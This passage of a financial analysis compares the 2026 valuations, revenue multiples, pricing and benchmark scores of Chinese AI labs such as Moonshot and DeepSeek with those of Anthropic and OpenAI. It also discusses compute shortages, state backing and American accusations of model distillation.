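The next table uses the figures closest to October. Anthropic appears twice because its last private valuation was five months old by then and it had no market valuation until November. The index scores are from version 5 of the Intelligence Index on 27 October. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Company | Valuation | Annual recurring revenue | Multiple | Best public model | Index score |
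|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | about $50 billion (October) | about $1 billion (August, estimated) | 50 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |
| DeepSeek | $74–91 billion (October) | $1 billion (September, reported) | 74–91 | V4.1 Flash 1017 | 32 |
| Z.ai | $67 billion (August, market price) | $1.8 billion (September, announced) | 37 | GLM-5.3 | – |
| MiniMax | $15 billion (August, market price) | $0.8 billion (August, announced) | 19 | – | – |
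| OpenAI | $852 billion (March) | over $40 billion (August, reported) | under 21 | GPT-6 Astra | 57 |
| Anthropic, last private round | $965 billion (May) | about $71 billion (September, from the S-1) | 14 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| Anthropic, IPO price | $1.5 trillion (November) | $81 billion (October, from the S-1) | 19 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |

OpenAI's row is the least reliable of the American ones. Its valuation dates from a $122 billion fundraising in March, according to Your AI Reference (2026), and its revenue from a press report in August. Investors would probably have valued the company differently by October. Anthropic's valuation rose by more than half between May and November, and if OpenAI's had risen by the same proportion, it would have been about 33 times the revenue reported in August.

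Z.ai's multiple also depends on the date used. *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months* (Dina, 2026) put its market value at $80 billion in June. *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) reported that it had at times exceeded $127.6 billion by mid-July. K3's launch then sent the shares down 40% in two days. On an ARR of $1.8 billion, those market values give multiples of 37 to 71. Gordon compared the peak with Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $106 million, which gives a multiple of about 1,200.

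The table does not account for gross margin, the share of revenue a company keeps after paying to run its models. DeepSeek's gross margin on model access was 82.9% from January to July, according to 张. PitchBook (2026), which researches private companies, estimated Anthropic's at about 44% in the second quarter. Dividing valuation by gross profit gives about 89 for DeepSeek before its new investment and 31 for Anthropic at its May valuation. By this measure, DeepSeek is about three times as expensive as Anthropic, compared with more than five times when measured by revenue. But gross margin excludes the cost of developing models, and DeepSeek uses over 70% of its computing power to train new ones.

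The companies also differ greatly in scale. Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion in October alone, while the four Chinese companies in the table had about $4.6 billion between them.

### Why a price per index point means little

Moonshot is valued at about $1.1 billion per benchmark point and Anthropic, at its May valuation, at $16.6 billion, about 15 times as much. Valuation per point is a poor measure of the price of capability because it depends on choices that have nothing to do with either company.

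Dividing a valuation by another measure makes sense only if zero means none of the thing being measured, as it does for revenue. Zero on the index does not mean zero capability, because one of its components is a chess-style rating from which Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, and it could have subtracted a different number.

Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, would score around 30 on version 5, so a buyer has little reason to pay a lab a premium for the first 30 points. Customers might reasonably count only the points above 30, as the next table does.

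| Lab | Valuation used | Per index point | Per point above 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | $50 billion | $1.1 billion | $3.1 billion |
| DeepSeek | $74 billion | $2.3 billion | $37 billion |
| OpenAI | $852 billion | $14.9 billion | $31.6 billion |
| Anthropic | $965 billion | $16.6 billion | $34.5 billion |

DeepSeek costs a seventh as much as Anthropic in one column and is the most expensive of the four in the other, although its valuation and model are the same in both. No fact about the labs can determine which column is right.

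Changes to the tests also distort the ratio. When version 5 of the index lowered K3.1 Pro's score from 55 to 46, Moonshot's price per point rose by 20%, although neither the model nor the valuation had changed.

Scores are also capped at 100, while valuations have no upper limit. Opus 5.5 scored 58 on version 5, so it could not double its score however good it became. Anthropic's valuation rose from $965 billion to $1.5 trillion in six months, while its best model's score stayed near 60 on successive versions of the index. Dividing valuation by score would make capability look 55% more expensive, but the valuation rose mainly because investors became more optimistic about the company's profits.

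Those expected profits are what investors are paying for. In the standard model of company value,

value today = sum over future years of (expected profit in year t ÷ (1 + r)^t)

where r is the yearly return that investors demand for taking the risk. A benchmark score does not appear in the formula. It matters only if it changes what investors expect a company to earn, and most of the profits that would justify these valuations are years away. By then the models in the October rankings will be obsolete.

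PitchBook calculated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation assumes revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and gross margins of 40% to 50%. At the same ratio of valuation to 2030 revenue, a $50 billion valuation for Moonshot would require revenue of about $18 billion to $23 billion that year, roughly 20 times its estimated August run rate. Anthropic would need to grow only about five- or sixfold from its September run rate. Applying Anthropic's ratio to Moonshot assumes that investors expect similar margins and risks from both companies, which is doubtful, but it gives an idea of how much growth Moonshot's price already includes.

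### Cheap by capability, expensive by revenue

Compared with Anthropic, Moonshot looks cheap for the quality of its best model but expensive for its revenue. In May, its valuation was about a nineteenth of Anthropic's, while most estimates put its best model a few months behind Anthropic's. Its revenue was about a seventy-first of Anthropic's, so its investors paid nearly four times as much per dollar of revenue.

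Both descriptions are true because Moonshot earns far less from a model of a given quality than Anthropic does. Investors who valued Moonshot at $50 billion discounted it heavily for its low revenue, but not in full. At Anthropic's private-market multiple of 14 times revenue, Moonshot would have been worth about $14 billion. The other $36 billion reflects the chance that its revenue will catch up with the quality of its models.

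DeepSeek was valued 50% higher than Moonshot, but its revenue was about the same and its score on the index was lower, so neither can explain the difference. Z.ai had almost twice Moonshot's revenue, and its ratio of valuation to revenue was a quarter lower.

If Moonshot's valuation stayed at $50 billion, it would need about $3.7 billion in ARR to match the multiple at Anthropic's private valuation. Its target for the end of 2026 is $2 billion, about half that amount. The target implies that ARR doubles every four months. If that pace continued, Moonshot would reach $3.7 billion around April 2027, shortly after its planned listing.

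## Weighing the explanations commentators gave

Few journalists tried to explain Moonshot's $50 billion valuation when it made headlines in October. Kitson presented the planned listing as a result of K3's benchmark scores. Euronews wrote that DeepSeek's fundraising was "fuelling bets on its own market debut", which describes investors' hopes but doesn't explain why they paid so much. 金融界 asked in a headline how long the "scarcity premium" on companies that make large models could last.

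In fuller arguments over the summer, some commentators said the Chinese labs were cheap given what their models could do, while others said they were expensive given how much those models could earn. Some also doubted that any benchmark lead lasts long enough to support a valuation. Some influences on the price, such as state backing and the threat of sanctions, have little to do with how good a model is. These explanations overlap, since someone can think Moonshot is expensive because its lead won't last.

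### The case that the labs are cheap

*The US-China AI race is getting much closer*, published by the investment platform Vested Finance after Moonshot's July round, compared Moonshot's $35 billion valuation with Anthropic's and OpenAI's and called the gap "enormous". It added that the American valuations are based on the assumption that a technological lead will later produce huge revenues.

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), published the day after K3's launch, similarly argued that K3 did not have to be the best model, because many buyers might prefer one that came close, cost 40% less and could run on their own machines. That would weaken the American labs' power to set prices and reduce their valuations. (K3's output price was 70% below Fable 5's, so Axios was probably using a cheaper American model for comparison, or comparing the cost of a whole task.) In *Meet Kimi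 K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, Ji and Pedone reported that Steve Hou, head of research at Silicon Data, also expected pressure on prices. Liu (2026), in *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?*, quoted Sunil Tirumalai of the bank UBS, who asked what would happen if Chinese models became much better and much cheaper.

These arguments are mostly about American companies. If Moonshot's valuation is inconsistent with Anthropic's, Moonshot may be too cheap or Anthropic too expensive. Only the first is a reason to buy Moonshot, because Anthropic's price can fall without Moonshot's rising. So far investors have not lowered Anthropic's valuation, which was over 50% higher at its November IPO price than in May, although K3 had come out in between.

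The small amount of money Moonshot has needed is better evidence that the company itself is cheap. 虎嗅网 put its 2026 fundraising at about $7.5 billion by late August, whereas OpenAI raised $122 billion in March alone. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) quotes Moonshot's president, Zhang Yutong, as saying early in the year that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to concentrate on research and efficiency. If a lab can stay a few months behind on a sixteenth of the money, its investors are getting a lot of capability for each dollar.

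Demand for Chinese models is also strong. According to Gordon, they accounted for 57% of the tokens American firms used in one week in July on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said the company had halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and Z.ai's GLM models. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, compared using a frontier model for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods". He told Axios that cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less for many routine tasks (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026).

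China AI Dispatch, a newsletter based on Chinese-language sources, gave reasons why Moonshot could ask for a hundred times its revenue. The clearest was that Databricks, an American data company raising money at a valuation of $188 billion, said Chinese open-source models were a key part of controlling its AI costs.

But a customer's savings don't add to the lab's income. If Databricks downloads an open model and runs it for its own staff, its shareholders benefit and the lab that made the model may earn nothing. OpenRouter's figures have a similar weakness. They count tokens, not dollars, so a lab can lead that ranking by charging very little.

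Buyers who want a cheap model can also get one from an American company. Max Weinbach, an analyst at Creative Strategies, told Ji and Pedone that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was better than K3 and still the cheapest option. Moonshot admitted at the launch that K3 had "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies may pay much more for a better user experience, even if benchmark scores hardly reflect it.

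Moonshot's revenue over the next year should help show whether its shares were cheap. If ARR stays near $1 billion, well short of the company's target, while Kimi models remain only a few months behind, then model quality isn't leading to sales and the shares were not cheap.

### The case that the labs are expensive

In June, before K3 came out, technology executives and investors were already warning that Chinese AI firms looked increasingly overvalued, according to Shen's *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued*. The same article included an estimate that Chinese models were only "100 days behind" American ones. Both can be true if good models earn their makers little. In July, just as Moonshot was preparing to ask for $50 billion, Dina wrote that open-weight AI was "proving a hard way to make money".

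Prices are the simplest evidence for this. The table shows what each lab would have earned from the same amount of usage at its prices when K3 came out.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Revenue from 1 trillion output tokens | Output tokens needed to earn $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | $50 million | 20 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | $15 | $15 million | 67 trillion |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | $4.40 | $4.4 million | 227 trillion |
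| DeepSeek V4 | $0.87 | $0.87 million | 1,149 trillion |

For equal usage, Moonshot would earn 30% as much revenue as Anthropic, and DeepSeek would earn about 1.8% as much.

These figures leave out input, the text a customer sends to the model. Sacra lists K3's input price as $3 per million tokens, or $0.30 for cached tokens, which the system has stored from an earlier request. A coding agent sends the same files repeatedly. Suppose it sends 10 million input tokens, 90% of them cached, and gets back 1 million output tokens. The customer pays $15 for the output, $3 for the new input and $2.70 for the cached input. The total is $20.70, 38% more than the price of the output alone. Models also need different numbers of tokens for the same job, so a model with a lower price per token isn't always cheaper to use.

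Price explains little of the difference in revenue between Moonshot and Anthropic. Anthropic's run rate in September was about 71 times Moonshot's estimated revenue, but Fable 5's output price was only 3.3 times K3's. If both companies sold only output tokens from these two models, Anthropic would have to sell about 21 times as many as Moonshot. This is a crude estimate because both also sell subscriptions and cheaper models. Still, Moonshot's main problem seems to be low sales volume rather than low prices.

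Low prices don't have to mean low profits, either. Gordon gives several reasons why Chinese models are cheap. Electricity costs less in China than in many parts of the United States, a shortage of advanced chips has forced the labs to use their hardware efficiently, and Chinese companies will accept lower margins to win customers. The last reason doesn't fit DeepSeek very well, since its gross margin on model access was 82.9%. At that margin, DeepSeek's price of $0.87 per million output tokens leaves about $0.72 of gross profit. Anthropic's estimated margin of 44% would leave $22 on Fable 5. By these figures, DeepSeek makes about a thirtieth as much gross profit per output token, a smaller gap than the one in prices.

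DeepSeek has also raised its prices without losing customers, according to Liang. This is probably the best evidence against the idea that competition will keep Chinese labs' prices permanently low. If V4's output price rose in line with the August increase, it ended up between $2 and $4, roughly an eighth to a quarter of K3's.

Free weights may be a bigger threat to revenue than low prices. More than 70% of Moonshot's revenue in July came from its API, which businesses and developers use to send requests to its models, according to China AI Dispatch. Any company with enough chips can offer the same service using the same weights. The newsletter argued that, with the product "given away for free", investors in an IPO are betting on Moonshot's ability to capture some of the business that grows up around its models.

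### K3's licence and the cloud talks

Moonshot has tried to protect that business with K3's licence. According to Sacra, a company that sells access to models as a service must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates together have revenue above $20 million in any 12 consecutive months. The threshold applies to the whole group's revenue, so Microsoft, Amazon and Google would all have to negotiate, however few of their customers used K3. This condition would not require payment from a small hosting company that sells access to K3, or from a business that runs the model only for its own staff.

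The exemption for small hosts is unlikely to cost Moonshot much. Fifty hosts just below the limit, each selling only K3, would take in about $1 billion a year, roughly what Moonshot itself earns, but that many such hosts seem very unlikely to exist. Large cloud companies matter far more because so many businesses already buy computing from them.

According to Sacra, Reuters reported in August that Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of K3-related revenue from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Sacra stresses that this was a negotiating position. Moonshot may never reach an agreement, or it may settle for less.

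If a cloud company sold K3's output at Moonshot's own price of $15 per million tokens, a 30% share would give Moonshot $4.50. Nearly all of that would be gross profit, because the cloud company would pay for the chips and electricity. If Moonshot sold the same tokens itself, it would keep $6.60 after running costs at Anthropic's estimated margin, or about $12.40 at DeepSeek's. Moonshot has not published its own margin, so these figures only give a range. But 30% would be a good rate for a company that is short of chips.

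Cloud sales would have to be large to change Moonshot's valuation. To add $1 billion a year to Moonshot's revenue, the three companies would have to sell $3.3 billion of K3, close to half of what Alibaba earns from all its AI products. They could also promote other open models, or their own, if Moonshot asked for too much.

K3's size gives Moonshot some further protection, because few customers can run the model themselves. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. Weinbach told Ji and Pedone that K3 needs Nvidia's latest systems to run well, which cost $4 million to $6 million per rack. For $5 million, a customer could instead buy about 333 billion output tokens from Moonshot without hiring anyone to maintain machines. Running K3 in-house therefore makes sense only for very heavy users, or for companies that can't send their data to China. But customers can also rent the chips,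 and hosting companies can spread the cost of a rack over many customers.

A signed deal with a large cloud company at or near 30% would be strong evidence that Moonshot can earn money from weights it gives away. Without one, the main evidence will be whether Moonshot can keep charging $15 while other companies offer the same model. According to China AI Dispatch, Zhang Yutong has said that open source is not only a race to the bottom on price. Moonshot is preparing to list, so it has an interest in making that claim.

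### The case that a lead doesn't last

In *Moonshot AI's IPO needs a new story after Kimi K3*, Cheng argued in August that investors pay extra for labs close to the frontier, and that labs rarely stay there for long. Most leading developers use similar designs and training methods. Once one company demonstrates a new capability, its rivals can often reproduce part of it through distillation and further training.

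Cheng had a recent example in the official version of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released on 12 August, less than four weeks after K3's launch. It scored lower than K3 on the Intelligence Index but cost less than a tenth as much per task. K3 appealed to customers because it combined near-frontier quality with a moderate price, and those who could accept slightly lower quality now had a much cheaper alternative.

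Cheng therefore thought Moonshot had good reason to list while K3 was still competitive, because it could use a temporary technical lead to raise money that would outlast it. Moonshot's change of plan fits this view. At the end of 2025, Yang Zhilin told staff that the company had more than 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) in cash and no urgent need to go public. Within days of K3's launch, Moonshot sent shareholders a resolution backing a Hong Kong listing and told investors that it might go public in as little as six months, according to China AI Dispatch.

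Investors can change their minds quickly, as they did about Z.ai after K3 came out. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model had been the Chinese industry's great success in June, and the company's shares had risen more than 1,100% by mid-July.

China AI Dispatch wrote that K3 sent "a listed Chinese rival" down 30% on the day of its launch, without naming the company. Gordon wrote that Z.ai's shares fell 40% in two days. The figures are compatible, because Z.ai lost almost 30% on the day after the announcement, and a further fall of about 14% on the next trading day would bring the total to 40%. If the shares started at their peak, when the company was worth HK$1 trillion ($127.6 billion), Z.ai lost about $51 billion in market value over the two days, roughly what Moonshot was worth in October.

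Other technology shares were falling too, but by much less. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index lost 1.6%, the Nasdaq 1.4% and the chipmaker TSMC 7%. Most of Z.ai's fall was therefore probably related to K3. This doesn't prove that investors had been paying for Z.ai's place in the rankings, because they may have expected K3 to take Z.ai's customers, or sold Z.ai shares to free up money for Moonshot's.

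Z.ai also kept most of its earlier gains after the fall. Shares that rise 1,100% reach 12 times their starting price, and a 40% drop leaves them at about 7 times. Losing the lead greatly reduced Z.ai's market value, but investors still valued it far above its listing price. In July it raised about $4 billion by selling new shares equal to 4.25% of the company, so even a short period of popularity can fund a lot of research.

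Axios cited a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to show how fast a lead can shrink. In May, Amodei said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and ten weeks later K3 rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks. The comparison is weakened by the fact that Amodei was talking about hacking. In July, the British and American testing institutes found K3's hacking skills well behind those of the best American models.

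Moonshot's supporters can reply that investors are paying for its ability to keep producing good models. Its three main releases since April, 87 and then 99 days apart, were all close to the frontier when they came out. If Moonshot can keep doing this every three months, it doesn't need any one model to stay there.

It does need the revenue from each model to cover the cost of the next one, and that is far from happening. At its estimated ARR of $1 billion, Moonshot would have taken in about $270 million during the 99 days between K3 and K3.1 Pro, and part of that would have gone to running the models. Sacra warns that a rival could narrow Moonshot's advantage before the company recovers its training costs, and that customers can switch models more easily than they can replace a business application built into their daily work.

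Investors may not follow the rankings closely. By early October K3 was at least nine points behind the leaders on the Intelligence Index, and the $50 billion round closed anyway. But investors may have agreed on the price in August, when K3 looked better. Revenue would be a more reliable test. If the prospectus shows that Moonshot's sales kept growing in September and early October, when K3 had clearly fallen behind, its customers care less about a benchmark lead than Cheng supposed.

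### State backing and scarce shares

China's National AI Industry Investment Fund was reportedly among the lead investors in Moonshot's July round, according to KrASIA's *Moonshot AI targets USD 50 billion valuation ahead of Hong Kong IPO*. The same state fund supplied only about 2% of DeepSeek's June round, so its money matters little in itself. Private investors may care more about what its presence suggests, such as easier approval for a listing, access to government customers or help in a crisis. None of this is guaranteed, and a state shareholder can also put its own priorities ahead of profit. Investors who paid extra for state backing would have been mistaken if the lab then failed to get permission to list.

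Both labs could have sold more shares than they offered. Moonshot's July round far exceeded its target, and institutions were registering how much they wanted to invest when the next round opened, TechNode reported. In June, DeepSeek's investors accepted shares without voting rights, which most buyers do only when they fear getting no shares at all. Some of the price probably reflects scarcity, since there are so few leading Chinese labs to choose from and only Z.ai and MiniMax are publicly traded.

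Scarcity can't fully explain the valuations. MiniMax and Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in the same month, yet Z.ai's revenue multiple in the autumn was about twice MiniMax's, so investors were clearly choosing between the labs. If Moonshot and DeepSeek both list in 2027, investors will have four companies to choose from instead of two, and much more stock to buy. If the valuations hold up after that, scarcity was never a large part of them.

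DeepSeek had an unusual reason to want a high valuation. Gordon wrote that its founder's hedge fund could have paid for years of research without outside money. China Money Network's *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China’s AI IPO Rush* (2026) reports that the company raised money partly to keep researchers whom rivals were trying to hire. DeepSeek offered its staff stock options, which are easier to value once outsiders have paid for shares. A higher share price makes the options more attractive, though staff may not get that price when they sell. The need to keep staff can explain why DeepSeek wanted a high valuation better than it can explain why outside investors agreed to one.

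### Computing power

Benchmarks don't measure how many customers a model's maker can serve. On 19 July, three days after K3's launch, Moonshot said that requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded its expectations and were approaching the limits of its computing clusters. K3 had just produced the largest one-day rise in ARR in Moonshot's history, but the company, according to Cheng, temporarily stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions to protect the service for existing subscribers.

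K3 was briefly among the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, but had dropped out by the time Cheng wrote in August. K2.5 and K2.6 had both made the list soon after their releases. Cheng suggested that K3 fell because of its price and the lack of computing capacity, not necessarily because users had rejected it.

Z.ai had the same difficulty earlier in the year. In February it publicly asked for help with its computing shortage, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations*, which uses the company's Chinese name, Zhipu. By the end of June it had spent more than 93% of its January IPO proceeds, much of it on research and computing.

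The American labs spend far more. According to Cheng, OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. Moonshot had about $1.5 billion in cash at the start of the year and raised roughly $6.5 billion by the end of July. If it had spent none of that, the $8 billion would have paid for about 58 days of OpenAI's computing.

DeepSeek may be trying to catch up. Liang Wenfeng told investors he would like to spend the company's new money within half a year if possible, according to notes of the meeting that circulated in China. Huxiu (虎嗅网) took this to mean the funds from both the June round and the next one, about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion). That would be a rate of $30 billion a year, or 60% of OpenAI's planned spending. DeepSeek and Z.ai are also building their own very large data centres.

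American export controls make the shortage harder to fix with money, because Chinese labs can't freely buy the best Nvidia chips. They can buy local chips instead. George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, told Gordon that a company could buy ten of these for the price of one from Nvidia, but he did not say how much computing power the ten would provide.

The chip shortage can justify a higher valuation if investors focus on the customers Moonshot could serve once it has the chips, or a lower one if they focus on its need to keep raising money to grow. The October round should show which view is right, since Moonshot can spend the proceeds on capacity. If it adds many more chips and its revenue hardly grows, demand rather than chip supply was limiting its growth.

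### American accusations and Chinese investigations

Anthropic first accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of large-scale distillation in February. It said they had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude and trained their own models on the results, according to Yicai Global. After K3 came out, a White House official also accused Moonshot of training it on restricted Nvidia chips, according to *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation*. Senior American officials were by then threatening an investigation and possible sanctions, according to a Chinese reporter's question in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

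On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency said in a joint advisory that Chinese developers had been extracting capabilities from leading American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (Associated Press, 2026).

Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) summarises the allegations against each lab. The agencies accused DeepSeek of running an organised campaign to produce training data for R1, the model that made it famous, and of falsely claiming to have needed very little computing power. They accused Moonshot of using data from GPT-4o to train K2 and "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. That month, Anthropic also accused Moonshot of routing requests to Claude and training its own software on the answers.

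Neither lab immediately answered the agencies' accusations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. Moonshot had also not responded publicly to Anthropic's September accusation when Sacra wrote its profile. According to MLex's *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures* (2026), the Chinese government called the allegations unfounded and accused the United States of double standards and of politicising a normal technical and commercial matter. It also said it would retaliate against measures that used the issue to hold back Chinese companies.

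Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before K3 came out, too late to shape most of the training of such a large model. The allegation is consistent with this timing because it concerns post-training. Florian Brand, a research engineer at Prime Intellect, told Ji and Pedone that distillation is only a small part of the training process and that fears about it are largely overblown. But post-training can matter a great deal, as the difference between K3 and K3.1 Pro shows.

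American companies also train on other labs' outputs. Thinking Machines used data from Kimi K2.5 for its Inkling model, and this supports the Chinese argument that the practice is normal. The cases differ somewhat, because Moonshot had released K2.5 for others to use, while Anthropic says the Chinese labs got access to its models through fraudulent accounts.

The accusations matter to investors because, if Moonshot depends on American models for part of its progress, American labs can make that progress slower and more expensive, and Moonshot's low spending is a misleading guide to the cost of building a model like K3. The agencies advised the labs to alter their answers to suspected distillers and to share information about distillation campaigns. An obvious test is whether Kimi models keep improving after American labs tighten their defences. K3.1 Pro came out six weeks after the advisory,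 but Moonshot could have collected the data for it earlier.

Moonshot could also lose customers because of government action. American companies are more likely to lobby for such action than to sue, according to Caixin Global, because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. In July, Congress was already questioning Airbnb and Cursor about their use of Chinese models. Moonshot has earned more than half its revenue abroad since February, so an American ban could do significant damage, although the company hasn't said how much of that revenue comes from the United States.

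The labs also face legal risks at home. In October, Kitson mentioned data security investigations involving both Moonshot and DeepSeek, but he did not say which agencies were investigating or what they suspected, and he included no reply from the labs or Chinese officials. It is therefore hard to tell whether the investigations were a serious threat or routine checks before a listing.

Chinese regulators had already influenced the plans for the IPO. Yang and Osawa's *Moonshot AI and Other Chinese Firms Weigh Corporate Overhaul* reports that Moonshot and other start-ups considered moving their legal base to China after Meta's deal for the AI company Manus was reversed. The securities regulator had signalled that it was less likely to approve listings by companies partly incorporated overseas. Moonshot moved its legal base in July, which removed one obstacle to the IPO.

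None of these risks visibly lowered either company's valuation in the autumn. Moonshot's round closed at the $50 billion it had been seeking since July, despite the September advisory, and DeepSeek completed its round after the investigations were reported. Investors may have allowed for legal trouble from the start, since Anthropic's first accusations were months old, or they may not have taken it seriously. Sanctions or a formal end to the investigations would help show which is true, because a large move in Moonshot's valuation after either one would mean that the $50 billion valuation had not fully reflected the legal risk.
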